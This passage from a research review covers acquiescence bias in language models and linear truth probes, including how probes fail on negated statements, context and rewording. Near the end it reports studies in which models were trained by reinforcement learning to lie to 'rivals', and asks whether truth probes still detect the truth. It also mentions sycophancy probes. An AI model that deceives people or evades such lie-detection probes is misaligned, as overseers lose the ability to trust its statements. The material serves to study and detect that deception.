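A factor model explains differences between respondents, so its result depends on what the researcher counts as a respondent. Meyer and colleagues counted each language model as a respondent and found that models with high averages on forward items also had them on reverse items, as happens when response style varies more between models than content does. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had each model play many employees. Within each of the 31 models they checked, scores on forward and reverse items were negatively correlated across employees.

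The questionnaires differed, but the choice of respondent is enough to reverse the sign. A model might add 0.8 points to every answer, whichever employee it is playing. The employees would differ in their attitudes to change but not in their response style, so the estimated content variance would be large and the style variance zero. This analysis would miss the model's strong bias. Using personas as respondents shows whether a model's style changes with the character it plays, but not whether the model has a style that all its characters share.

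Repeated runs of one model can't serve as the respondents either, because a study of how models differ in acquiescence has to treat each model as one respondent. Sühr and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without personas and got the same answer to most items on every run, even at settings meant to increase randomness. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė later removed the employee profiles from their requests to decision models, the deterministic models returned the same 68 answers every time. When runs do vary, the variation shows how noisy the model is. Contreras had 15 runs from each of 25 models in each half of the data, but weighted each run by one fifteenth so that the sample still counted as 25 respondents.

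### Related models and small samples

Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so they should not be counted as independent respondents. Suppose a researcher tests three models from each of 20 developers, and response styles correlate at 0.5 within a developer. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the average style across these 60 models is estimated only as precisely as it would be from 60/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 30 independent models.

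Contreras repeated the factor analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. At least 90% of the retained items stayed on their original factor. But without OpenAI's four models, the similarity between the old and new verbosity factors fell to 0.61, below the 0.95 usually required to call two factors equivalent. One developer can thus largely determine a factor. Overall, though, models from the same developer may be only slightly more alike than models from different developers. On a score that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė use to compare whole sets of answers, pairs from the same company averaged 0.77 and pairs from different companies 0.73.

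The number of models also limits precision. If forward and reverse averages were uncorrelated across 25 independent models, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.40 to +0.40. In the covariance example, style could then account for anywhere from 30% to 70% of the variance.

### Whether style is constant across items

The random-intercept model assumes that a respondent's style affects every item equally. For factual questions, this is the assumption most likely to fail. In Braun's legal tasks, Llama 3.1 8B leaned clearly toward "no" on liability clauses and very strongly toward "yes" on definitions. A single b for that model would average these opposite tendencies and predict neither.

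Response style can also depend on the item format. Contreras wrote some items as statements to rate and others as scenarios with four possible responses, both meant to measure the same 12 tendencies. Models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. The formats may provoke different styles or measure different content. Either way, a style estimated in one format may not carry over to the other.

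Some statistical models relax the assumption that items work the same way for every language model. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) fits item response models to political questions and allows a check for items that work differently for different model families. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) places language models and items in a shared space and lets the distance between them affect the chance of a correct answer, so a language model can be unusually good at some items and bad at others. But if every language model can have a different bias on every item, we can't separate that bias from what the model believes about the item. A reasonable compromise is to let response style vary between topics and formats, but not between individual statements.

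The researcher's choice of scale also matters. As in Huang's formula for moral dilemmas, a constant bias b inside the logistic function changes the percentages much more for close calls than for confident answers. An analysis of percentages would therefore find biases of different sizes even where a single b explains them all.

### Whether capable models differ enough

Capable models may answer nearly all ordinary factual questions correctly. If every model calls "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is in Japan" false, the answers to each statement don't vary across models, and a factor model has no variance to explain. Personality items avoid this problem because they have no right answer. A researcher who wants to study factual judgment needs statements that are hard even for the best models.

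Probabilities help too, because they can differ between models that give the same answer. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) develops an item response model that uses both probabilities and right/wrong answers. Probabilities were available for only seven of the 25 models Contreras tested, but repeated sampling is a good substitute. For those seven, scores averaged over 30 runs agreed almost perfectly with scores calculated from the probabilities.

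### Differences between models and the lean of one model

A factor model estimates how much respondents differ in response style, but it does not by itself show how far any of them leans toward agreeing. Like the correlation between forward and reverse averages, it does not detect a bias that all the language models share equally, so the estimated style variance could be zero even if every model were biased.

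One model's lean can be measured without any other models, as long as there is a neutral point to compare it with. On a separate 50-item questionnaire without personas, Sühr and colleagues rescored the reverse items and subtracted their average from the forward average. This difference, which is twice the b of the half-sum formula, was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. On a five-point scale, GPT-4 therefore agreed too much by about 0.3 points and the other two by about 0.75. The average difference for about a million people was close to zero. The leans of these three language models were easy to estimate even though the statistical model with an acquiescence factor had failed for them.

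Contreras's results on a standard extraversion scale show how average acquiescence gets confused with differences in acquiescence between models. Across the 25 models, the forward items averaged 3.89 and the rescored reverse items 3.26, which is evidence that the models agreed too readily on average. The reliability of the whole scale was only 0.17, compared with 0.93 for the forward items alone. Contreras attributes the low reliability to the gap between the averages, but a gap that was the same for all models would not affect reliability, which depends on how answers vary together. The low reliability suggests, less directly, that the tendency to agree was much stronger in some models than in others.

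True/false statements have a further problem, because true statements may be easier to recognise than false ones. In the formula for P("true"), the predictions stay the same if every model's b rises by 0.5, every true item's β falls by 0.5 and every false item's β rises by 0.5. Researchers therefore can't distinguish a shared lean toward "true" from a difference in difficulty, however many models they test, so they have to write true and false statements that are equally hard.

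### A design for true/false statements

Comparisons offer a way to do this, because swapping the two names reverses the claim without a "not". Schubert and Donizetti were both born in 1797, Schubert in January and Donizetti in November. This one fact determines the answers to four statements:

| Statement | Correct answer | Polarity |
|---|---|---|
| Schubert was born before Donizetti | True | Affirmative |
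| Donizetti was born before Schubert | False | Affirmative |
| Donizetti was not born before Schubert | True | Negated |
| Schubert was not born before Donizetti | False | Negated |

A researcher could write 240 such sets, 40 in each of six subjects with settled records, such as composers' birth dates, the publication of novels and the launch of spacecraft. Dates that are closer together make the questions harder. Pilot tests on models outside the main study could then identify sets that models get right about 60–90% of the time, along with some that challenge the strongest models.

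The respondents would be 60 models from at least 20 developers, without personas and each at one fixed reasoning setting. Each statement would go into a new conversation, because earlier answers can influence later ones. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė split their questionnaire into 12 separate requests, Llama 4 Maverick's scale scores shifted by as much as 1.26 standard deviations. Letters would stand for "true" and "false". The letter assignments and printed order would be crossed, as in Huang's study, so each statement would need four prompts. With five repeats, each model would give 19,200 short answers, for a total of about 1.15 million, slightly fewer than Huang collected.

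The statistical model would be

P("true") = σ(t_j(θ_is + β_p − n_j ν_i) + b_i + u_is)

Model i's knowledge of subject s is θ_is. The easiness β_p is the same for all four statements in set p, which fixes the neutral point for b. The indicator n_j is 1 for negated statements and 0 for affirmative ones, and ν_i measures how much negation weakens the model's judgment. The model's general response style is b_i, and u_is is its departure from that style in subject s. Two further terms would capture preferences for a letter and a position, and b_i would include a part shared by all models from the same developer.

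The average of b across models would measure their shared tendency to accept or reject statements, and the variance of b would measure how much the models differ in that tendency. Each model's own b, with an interval around it, would show which way that model leans. If u varied much more than b, the models' tendencies would depend on the subject, and they would have no general response style.

Before collecting any answers, the researcher should simulate 60 models with known biases and check that the software recovers those biases, because the 2023 fit produced no solution. The researcher should also test the real data without relying on a fit index. One way would be to estimate each model's b from four subjects and use it to predict the surplus of "true" answers in the other two, and then in ordinary claims such as "This town is in Portugal", again with equal numbers of true and false versions.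 If the predictions failed, it would be better to report a separate criterion for each subject than a single acquiescence score.

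## Truth directions and their dependence on negation

Balanced questionnaires and factor models start from a language model's answers, so they have to separate its judgments from its response style. A truth probe can use activations from before the model answers, but this may not avoid response style altogether, because what the probe learns depends heavily on its training statements. Negation is the best-studied example. An otherwise accurate probe can be wrong almost every time when the statements contain the word "not".

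### How to find a truth direction

The simplest truth probe is the difference of means, which is the average activations of true statements minus the average activations of false ones. This difference is a direction whose entries serve as weights, and a new statement's score is the weighted sum of its activations, usually those at the final full stop. Researchers then need to test the probe on new topics, because a probe trained on statements about cities may have learned something about geography instead of truth, and would then fail on Spanish vocabulary.

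Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared the difference of means with logistic regression on Meta's Llama 2 models and explained why the two can give different directions. Suppose truth moves the activations along (1, 0), while sentence length, an unrelated feature, moves them along (0.6, 0.8). If length varies equally among true and false statements, it cancels out of the difference of means, which points along (1, 0). Logistic regression instead finds the direction that best separates true statements from false ones. If length varies a lot, that direction is near (0.8, −0.6), where length has no effect on the score. It still classifies well, but it is 37 degrees away from the truth direction.

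To find where in a sentence a model stores its judgment, Marks and Tegmark took two prompts that differed only in whether Chicago or Toronto was "in Canada". They copied activations from one prompt into the other, one token and one layer at a time, and watched how the model's answer changed. The answer depended on the activations at the city's name, the end of the statement (including the full stop), and the last token of the prompt. The end of the statement was the most likely place for a judgment of the whole sentence, so they trained their probes on the activations there.

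A truth probe might only be detecting plausible text, since "Paris is in France" is both true and a likely string of words. Negated statements help to rule this out. In the largest model, truth correlated with text probability at +0.85 for statements about cities but −0.63 for their negations, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text with likely or unlikely endings, and these did worse than chance on some of the true/false datasets. But probes trained on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95% of Spanish translations correctly in the two larger models.

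### Changing the model's answer

A direction can classify statements accurately even if the model does not use it. To test whether the model uses it, Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the activations over a false statement, or subtracted it from the activations over a true one, and measured how the model's answer changed. The prompt contained two labelled examples followed by a statement such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", which the model had to label TRUE or FALSE.

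They scaled the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means the model treats a false statement as it normally treats a true one, or the reverse. For example, suppose the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE is normally +0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones. If the intervention raises the difference for false statements to +0.5, its effect is (0.5 + 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.6), or 0.79.

| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
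|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the difference-of-means probe had a much larger effect than the logistic regression probe, although both classified the translations about equally well. This fits the example in which logistic regression finds a direction that differs from the truth direction.

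The last row weakens the case that these directions represent truth, because adding the likely-text direction changed many answers even though its probe judged truth poorly. One possible explanation is that truth and text probability had a correlation of 0.95 on the translations. The measure also counts any shift from FALSE toward TRUE, so a direction that only favoured the word "TRUE" could score well. The intervention is good evidence that a direction affects the verdict, but weaker evidence of what the direction represents.

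More recent interventions use several directions at once. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for cones, which are sets of directions in which every direction affects whether a model treats a statement as true. Intervening with these cones reliably flipped answers to factual statements in several model families, which suggests that a single direction misses part of what drives these answers.

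### The failure on negated statements

The problem with negation came to light in 2023, when Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined some early truth probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Azaria and Mitchell had trained these small neural networks to separate true from false statements, but the probes failed on negated versions of the statements. Marks and Tegmark thought this suggested that the probes had learned a feature that merely correlated with truth in the training statements. One candidate is how closely the terms in a statement are associated. Paris and France are closely associated both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false.

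Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations of Llama 2 13B for statements about cities and for the negations of those statements. In early layers, the direction that separated true from false statements was opposite for the two sets. Somewhat later, the two directions were at right angles, and in later layers they lined up.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions instead of one. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let the polarity p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from noise, the activations are

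a = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

μ is the average over all statements. The general truth direction t_G separates true from false statements, whether they are affirmative or negated. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P also separates them, but it reverses when the statement contains "not".

In a training set with only affirmative statements, p is always +1, so the activations are μ + τ(t_G + t_P). The average for true statements minus the average for false ones is 2(t_G + t_P), so the probe learns the direction t_G + t_P. With only negated statements, p is −1 and the probe learns t_G − t_P. Neither probe isolates t_G, but each will appear to work very well on the kind of statement it was trained on.

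Suppose that t_G and t_P are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 1.2. The probe trained only on affirmative statements gives a true affirmative statement a score of 1 + 1.44 = +2.44 and a false one −2.44. It gives a true negated statement 1 − 1.44 = −0.44 and a false one +0.44, so it ranks false negated statements above true ones. If the noise is small, its AUROC is close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones.

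The probe reverses whenever t_P is longer than t_G, whether or not the two are at right angles. The dot product of (t_G + t_P) and (t_G − t_P) is the squared length of t_G minus the squared length of t_P, because the cross terms cancel, and this is negative when t_P is longer.

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes the problem, because t_P cancels out of the averages and leaves 2t_G. An unequal mixture also helps. If a share n of the training statements is negated, the probe learns t_G + (1 − 2n)t_P and gives a true negated statement a score of 1 − 1.44(1 − 2n), which is positive when n exceeds about 15%. At 20%, the score is only +0.14, compared with +1.86 for a true affirmative statement, so the ranking is correct but noise can easily obscure it.

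### How well the two-direction probe works

Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in models from several families, including Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. They built a classifier from this pattern and compared it with logistic regression, the difference of means and contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction from pairs of opposite statements without truth labels.

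Bürger and colleagues' accuracy figures differ between versions of their work. One abstract gives 95% on simple lies and 82% on more complex, realistic ones, which was 12% and 11% better than an earlier approach. The published abstract gives 94% on both. Their slides give 93.8 ± 1.5% on 52 realistic scenarios, in which the model produces a lie after some preliminary context. A summary of the work gives 95% for the new classifier on these scenarios, 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search.

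The realistic test has only 52 scenarios, so the 94% accuracy is a rough estimate, with a standard error of about three percentage points. The advantage over logistic regression is probably still real. The simple statements are better evidence for the two directions because researchers can set their truth and polarity exactly.

### Why the polarity-sensitive direction is not acquiescence

t_P makes a probe treat sentences differently according to their form, but it is not a response style. Its coefficient, τp, is +1 when the proposition without the "not" is true and −1 when that proposition is false. "Paris is not in Japan" is true, but its τp is −1 because "Paris is in Japan" is false. A tendency to say yes would instead add the same amount to every row of the table.

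| Statement | Truth, τ | Polarity, p | Truth without "not", τp | Yes-saying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

A model whose answers depended only on t_P would label both statements about France "true" and both about Japan "false", regardless of the "not". A model with pure acquiescence bias would label all four "true".

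The two invented models from the discussion of balanced keying show the same difference in their answers. Any four rates of answering "true" can be written as a constant plus a multiple of each of τ, p and τp. For Model A, whose rates were 0.95, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.25 in the order of the table, this gives

0.525 + 0.25τ + 0.10p + 0.075τp

For Model B, with rates of 0.95, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.30, it gives 0.625 + 0.325τ. Model B's surplus of "true" answers comes entirely from the constant, which is 0.125 above the neutral point of 0.5. Model A's constant is only 0.025 above neutral, and most of its apparent bias comes from the p and τp terms, which describe how it handles negation.

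In the formula for activations, a uniform tendency to say yes would be part of μ. It would shift the average activations for true and false statements equally, so subtracting one average from the other would remove it. Finding t_P in a model is therefore not evidence of acquiescence, and removing t_P from a probe does not correct for acquiescence.

### Whether the model, the probe or the layer is at fault

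Later studies agree that probes often fail on negation but explain the failures differently. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute them to the model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, using eight Llama models. In Llama 2 7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They worked on four topics in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned 70B model. In most of the stronger models, the choice of probe made almost no difference, which also suggests that the probes did not cause the failures.

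A probe counted as successful if its AUROC was above 0.5, so a nearly useless probe at 0.55 would pass. The counts therefore include every model in which the ranking was no longer backwards, even if the probe was still unreliable.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports results for probes trained and tested on negated statements, instead of probes carried over from affirmative ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, a non-linear probe separated true from false negated statements as well as it did the originals, so the paper attributes failures on negation to the trained probe, not to the model's representation.

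The two-direction model fits both results. A probe trained on affirmative statements learns t_G + t_P and can fail on negated ones, while a probe trained on negated statements learns t_G − t_P and can classify them perfectly. Success after retraining shows that the model still separates true from false negated statements, but not that it uses the same direction for both kinds of statement.

The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* covers every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on the negations was close to 0. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both affirmative and negated statements.

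The lengths of the two directions changed accordingly. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, they explained about 33% each, and in later layers t_G explained more than t_P. If these shares are proportional to squared lengths, the formula predicts that the ranking of negated statements is completely reversed at layer 7 and not useful at layer 12.

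*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* argues that the two-dimensional pattern Bürger and colleagues found is not a universal feature, because they analysed layer 12, where the model was in transition. Bao and colleagues also used layers close to this transition, 12 and 13, for the 8B models, so their mixed result for those models may reflect the choice of layer as much as the models' ability. Layer choice is unlikely to explain everything, though, because Llama 2 7B barely separated true from false on five of the six topics, even at the layers where separation is usually good.

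A probe's high accuracy on affirmative statements is no evidence against this failure, because the probe scores just as well on them in layers where it ranks every negated statement backwards.

### Conjunctions, questions and counting

Bao and colleagues tested truth probes on logical forms other than negation. They trained the probes on single statements, both affirmative and negated, and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". In Llama 3.1 8B, all four kinds of probe ranked true statements above false ones better than chance for both forms. They did better with "and" than with "or" on three of the topics. An ordinary probe test gave an AUROC of 1.0 on the trained model but between 0.50 and 0.58 on the same model with random weights, so the probes were not creating the separation by themselves.

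Bao and colleagues also applied the probes to question answering. One test used 50 questions from each of 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with one right and one wrong answer to each question. Another used 20 sampled answers to each question in a trivia collection. They report that the probes generalised to both tasks, and suggest using the probes to filter out unreliable answers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* describes the transfer as weaker than for "and", "or" and "not", and points out that the exam questions differ from the training statements in too many ways to tell why it is weaker.

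Its own experiments vary the difficulty while keeping the subject fixed. One task asks whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany, so a model that knows where each city is must still count the German ones. At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on single statements about cities transferred well to negations and to pairs joined by "and", but poorly to this kind of counting. A probe trained on an easier counting task, with lists of two cities, had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. One trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the information was present, but along a different direction.

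Arithmetic gave similar results. Probes trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", did much worse on expressions with two operations and worse still on those with three. But the one-operation probes had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the factual tasks that required no counting. The number of steps the model needs may therefore matter more than whether the statement is about cities or numbers. Tasks with more steps also have longer sentences, so the design does not fully isolate the number of steps.

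### Instructions and context

Most truth probes use bare statements, but people who ask a model for a judgment add a question. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compares a bare statement with the same statement placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the truth directions for the two formats were almost at right angles. Probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy in some layers when applied to the question format. Replacing the final colon with a full stop gave consistent results in the layers that mattered, so punctuation did not cause the difference.

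By contrast, different instructions to judge a statement gave very similar directions, even when one asked for "TRUE or FALSE" and another asked whether the model was "able to evaluate" the statement. Instructions also improved some transfers, such as that of the one-operation arithmetic probes to simple facts, where the average AUROC rose from 0.96 to 1.0. Asking for a verdict may cause the model to compute truth more uniformly. It may also cause the model to prepare an affirmative or negative reply, which all these instructions would share and which would help the probe just as much.

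Surrounding text also affects the truth direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters were instructed to support or refute a statement, with or without a relevant passage. The truth direction for each statement was the difference between the activations for its true and false completions. The directions with and without the passage were nearly perpendicular in early layers and much more similar in middle layers. For Llama and Mistral, the angle between them was smallest near layer 15. It never reached zero, and it was consistently larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed.

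These vectors isolate truth less well than those from plain statements. For a true statement, the true completion supports it and the false one refutes it, so the difference between them also includes the instruction to support or refute. Because that instruction is the same with and without the passage, it could partly explain the small angles in the middle layers, even if context changed the representation of truth a good deal.

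In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2025), Schouten and colleagues tested context more directly by placing supporting or contradicting sentences, some of them negated, before the statement to be judged. They found that the probes were generally sensitive to context, but often responded to context that should have made no difference to whether the statement was true. A probe score therefore depends partly on the surrounding text, so comparing two models or two prompts requires the same text around each statement.

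### Rewording and the information in the text

Small changes in wording can also weaken the separation between true and false. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. It trained new probes on each altered version to test whether the model still separated true statements from false ones at all. Before these changes, linear probes, non-linear probes and answer probabilities for Llama 3.1 8B all had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple true/false statements. All three scores fell as the text became less like ordinary writing, and the score for answer probabilities fell fastest.

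Of the models tested, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B showed the steepest fall in separability, despite its size. It was also the only model in which Bao and colleagues' probes had transferred to negation on all six topics. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies altered the statements in different ways and only one retrained its probes. A model can represent truth consistently under negation and still separate true from false statements less clearly when the text is garbled, so no single test establishes that its truth direction is robust.

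A probe may also merely pick up clues in the text. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examined Marks and Tegmark's datasets with a classifier that used only short sequences of letters and words, with no language model. The classifier performed near chance on most datasets but scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on the two sets of number comparisons. In those sets, the wording alone predicts the answer, since a statement that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true.

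A high score within those two datasets is therefore poor evidence that a model represents truth. Transfer between topics is much better evidence. The text classifier trained on number comparisons scored 0.49 on Spanish translations, while the published probes scored 0.97. Garg calculates that the probes achieved 94% of the possible improvement over the text classifier, or (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49). When trained on cities and their negations and tested on negated translations, the text classifier scored 0.50 and the probes scored 0.96 to 0.99.

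Marks and Tegmark's central claim therefore holds up under this check. However, the text classifier has no access to the model's tendencies, so outperforming it does not show that a probe detects only truth in the model's internal representations.

### Kinds of truth and statements without a truth value

A direction that transfers among factual topics may still fail on other kinds of truthfulness. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on factual truth do not detect sycophancy, and that sycophancy probes do not detect factual errors. Post-training seems to widen this gap by moving sycophancy further from the other types of truth. But training probes on all the types together still produced a direction that worked across them.

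This reduces the disagreement about universality. Models may have both a general truth direction and several specialised ones, and a probe trained on one narrow dataset will use whichever separates that dataset best. If such a probe fails on other datasets, a general direction may still exist, just as t_G may exist when a probe fails on negated statements. Even if a general direction exists, a particular probe may not have found it.

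Some statements have no truth value that a model could know, such as a claim about the location of an invented town. A probe with two classes must still classify them as true or false. Suppose true statements average +1 on the probe, false ones −1, and statements about invented towns −0.3. The probe then classifies most statements about invented towns as false if the threshold is zero, but as true if it is −0.5. Either result could be mistaken for a bias in the model, although it comes from the researcher's choice of threshold.

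In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad replaced the two-way true-or-false probe with one that adds a third class for statements that are neither. Their probe also uses the activations of all the tokens in a statement, not only the last. The third class keeps a lack of knowledge from being counted as acceptance or rejection, but it does not by itself remove response style.

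## Whether a truth direction can absorb a tendency to say yes

A truth probe needs no answer word, but it could still pick up a model's response style from the activations it learns from. For that to happen, four things must hold:

1. The model's activations represent the answer it is about to give, along a direction that differs from the truth direction.
2. In the training examples, "yes" answers go with true statements more often than with false ones.
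3. The probe reads a layer and token where the model represents its coming answer.
4. The model says "yes" to some false statements because it accepts statements too readily, and not because it has the facts wrong.

The probe would then score those false statements too high. Good evidence supports the first three conditions in some settings, but nobody seems to have tested the fourth alongside them.

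### A constant tendency moves only the threshold

Suppose the average activations are μ + t for true statements and μ − t for false ones. If a tendency to say yes adds the same vector v to every activation, both averages shift by v and their difference stays the same, so the difference-of-means probe keeps its direction. Logistic regression also keeps its direction w, because it fits an intercept too, and lowering the intercept by w·v gives every statement its old score.

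The tendency to say yes can still affect a probe's verdicts if the threshold is fixed. Suppose a probe's scores average +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. With a threshold of zero, the probe classifies 84% of true statements and 16% of false ones as true. If the tendency adds 0.5 to every score, those rates rise to 93% and 31%. The criterion c falls from 0 to −0.5, while the sensitivity d' stays at 2 and the AUROC at 0.92. Raising the threshold to 0.5 restores the original rates.

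A direction can therefore absorb only something that differs between the true and false training statements. A uniform readiness to say yes does not differ between them, but the answers themselves do. Let r be +1 when the model is about to answer "yes" and −1 when it is about to answer "no", and let u be the direction along which its activations represent this. With τ as +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, the activations are

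a = μ + τt + ru

If the model says "yes" to a share H of the true training statements and a share FA of the false ones, half the difference of means is

t + (H − FA)u

The amount of u in the probe thus depends on how well the model's answers separate true from false, and hardly at all on whether the model favors "yes" or "no". The amount is zero for a model that always says "yes", because H − FA = 0, and largest for an accurate model that favors neither answer.

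The probe makes more errors when it is applied to statements on which the model's answers are less accurate. Suppose H is 0.95 and FA is 0.05 in training, and t and u are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 1.2. A statement's score is then τ + 1.30r. False statements that the model accepts score +0.30, and true statements that it rejects score −0.30. The probe's output therefore always matches the model's answer, so on a new topic where the model says "yes" to 40% of false statements, the probe classifies the same 40% as true.

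### Labels that agree with the model's own verdict

The simplest way to get u into a probe is to use the model's answers as the training labels. Half the difference of means is then u plus a multiple of t. The coefficient of u is 1 however inaccurate the model is, and the coefficient of t is the share of "yes" answers that are right minus the share of "no" answers that are wrong.

Labels from an answer key can have nearly the same effect, because a competent model's judgments mostly match the key. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examines cases where the judgments and the key differ. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each of a set of mathematics problems and questions about film actors eight times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu kept one of each and asked the model in a separate turn whether it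 believed the answer was correct. Lu took the activations from the end of the answer, before asking the model to judge it.

Lu trained a difference-of-means probe on right and wrong answers in one of two subjects and tested it in the other. A probe for correctness should score a right answer that the model rejects above a wrong answer that the model endorses. In all eight combinations of model and transfer direction, the probe usually ranked the wrong answer higher, with a probability between 0.57 and 0.87, although Lu had not used the model's judgements in training.

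Lu then used the judgements to estimate one direction for correctness and another for endorsement. The endorsement direction transferred between subjects every time, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93 on the conflicting cases. The correctness direction scored between 0.17 and 0.44, so it ranked those cases backwards. This may be because yes/no labels don't record how firmly a model endorses an answer. A model probably endorses right answers more firmly than wrong ones, so comparing right and wrong answers within the endorsed group would still pick up some difference in endorsement.

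A preference for the word "yes" doesn't explain the results. On two more sets of questions, Lu replaced "yes" and "no" with X and Y and averaged over both assignments of the letters. The endorsement direction still carried over better than the correctness direction in all 16 comparisons, although four were inconclusive because they had very few rejected right answers.

However, a model may endorse a wrong answer because it is mistaken rather than because it tends to say yes, and a probe that tracks the endorsement is then tracking what the model holds true. Lu leaves open whether the signal reflects a check on correctness, or endorsement and commitment. The sample includes only confident judgements on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so it does not show how often an ordinary probe would be wrong.

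*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a correctness probe learns which answers the model assigns higher probability, and that this predicts correctness to the extent that probability and correctness are correlated in the training data.

### Training sets where the true answer is always "yes"

If every training prompt asks "Is this statement true?", a model that knows the facts says "yes" to exactly the true statements. The labels "true" and "about to say yes" then agree on every example, so even perfect accuracy on similar examples can't show which label a probe trained on these prompts has learned.

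*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then a speaker asks the model for it. The prescribed answer is the true value if the speaker is an ally and the opposite value if the speaker is a rival. The model answers with a letter, and the meanings of the letters change from trial to trial.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time, and repeated the training three times. At the final layer, a truth probe trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The 0.006 need not mean that the model had hidden the truth, because the same scores rank the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.994. The 0.994 follows from the labels alone, since reversing them turns any AUROC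 into one minus itself.

When the two labels are aliased, a probe can follow either one. Jayabahu also tested Llama 3.1 8B under different instructions to lie, without extra training. A probe trained on one prompt's ally trials scored 0.080 on that prompt's rival trials, while a probe trained on another prompt's ally trials scored 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both probes had classified the ally trials perfectly.

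Two of the reinforcement learning runs produced something closer to a response style. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B learned to tell rivals the same value whatever the bit was. Their ally-trained probes did not reverse on rival trials, scoring 0.815 and 0.969. A constant answer shifts every rival score by the same amount, so it should not change their ranking, and here it mostly did not.

The mixed probe's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, partly because the probe had about 700 training examples, against about 350 for the ally-trained one, and Jayabahu did not compare them at equal size. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may detect a copy of the prompt rather than a judgement. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a mixed probe still reached 1.000 in the deeper layers of Gemma-2-9B, but no model in that version of the task combined reliable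 lying with an ally-trained score near zero. All the answers were single letters in a game about lying, so the experiment shows that the ambiguity exists but does not measure how much it matters for ordinary factual statements.

*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* tests a setting closer to ordinary use. Models judged whether proposed answers to exam and trivia questions were correct, and a difference-of-means probe took as input the final-layer activations just before the reply. The probe was trained with the prompt "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No." and had an AUROC of 0.815 with that prompt. The table shows the results under other instructions, averaged over 14 pairs of model and dataset.

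| New instruction | Original probe | Original probe after correction | Probe retrained on the new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" means correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| "False" means correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| 0 means correct | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
| "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |

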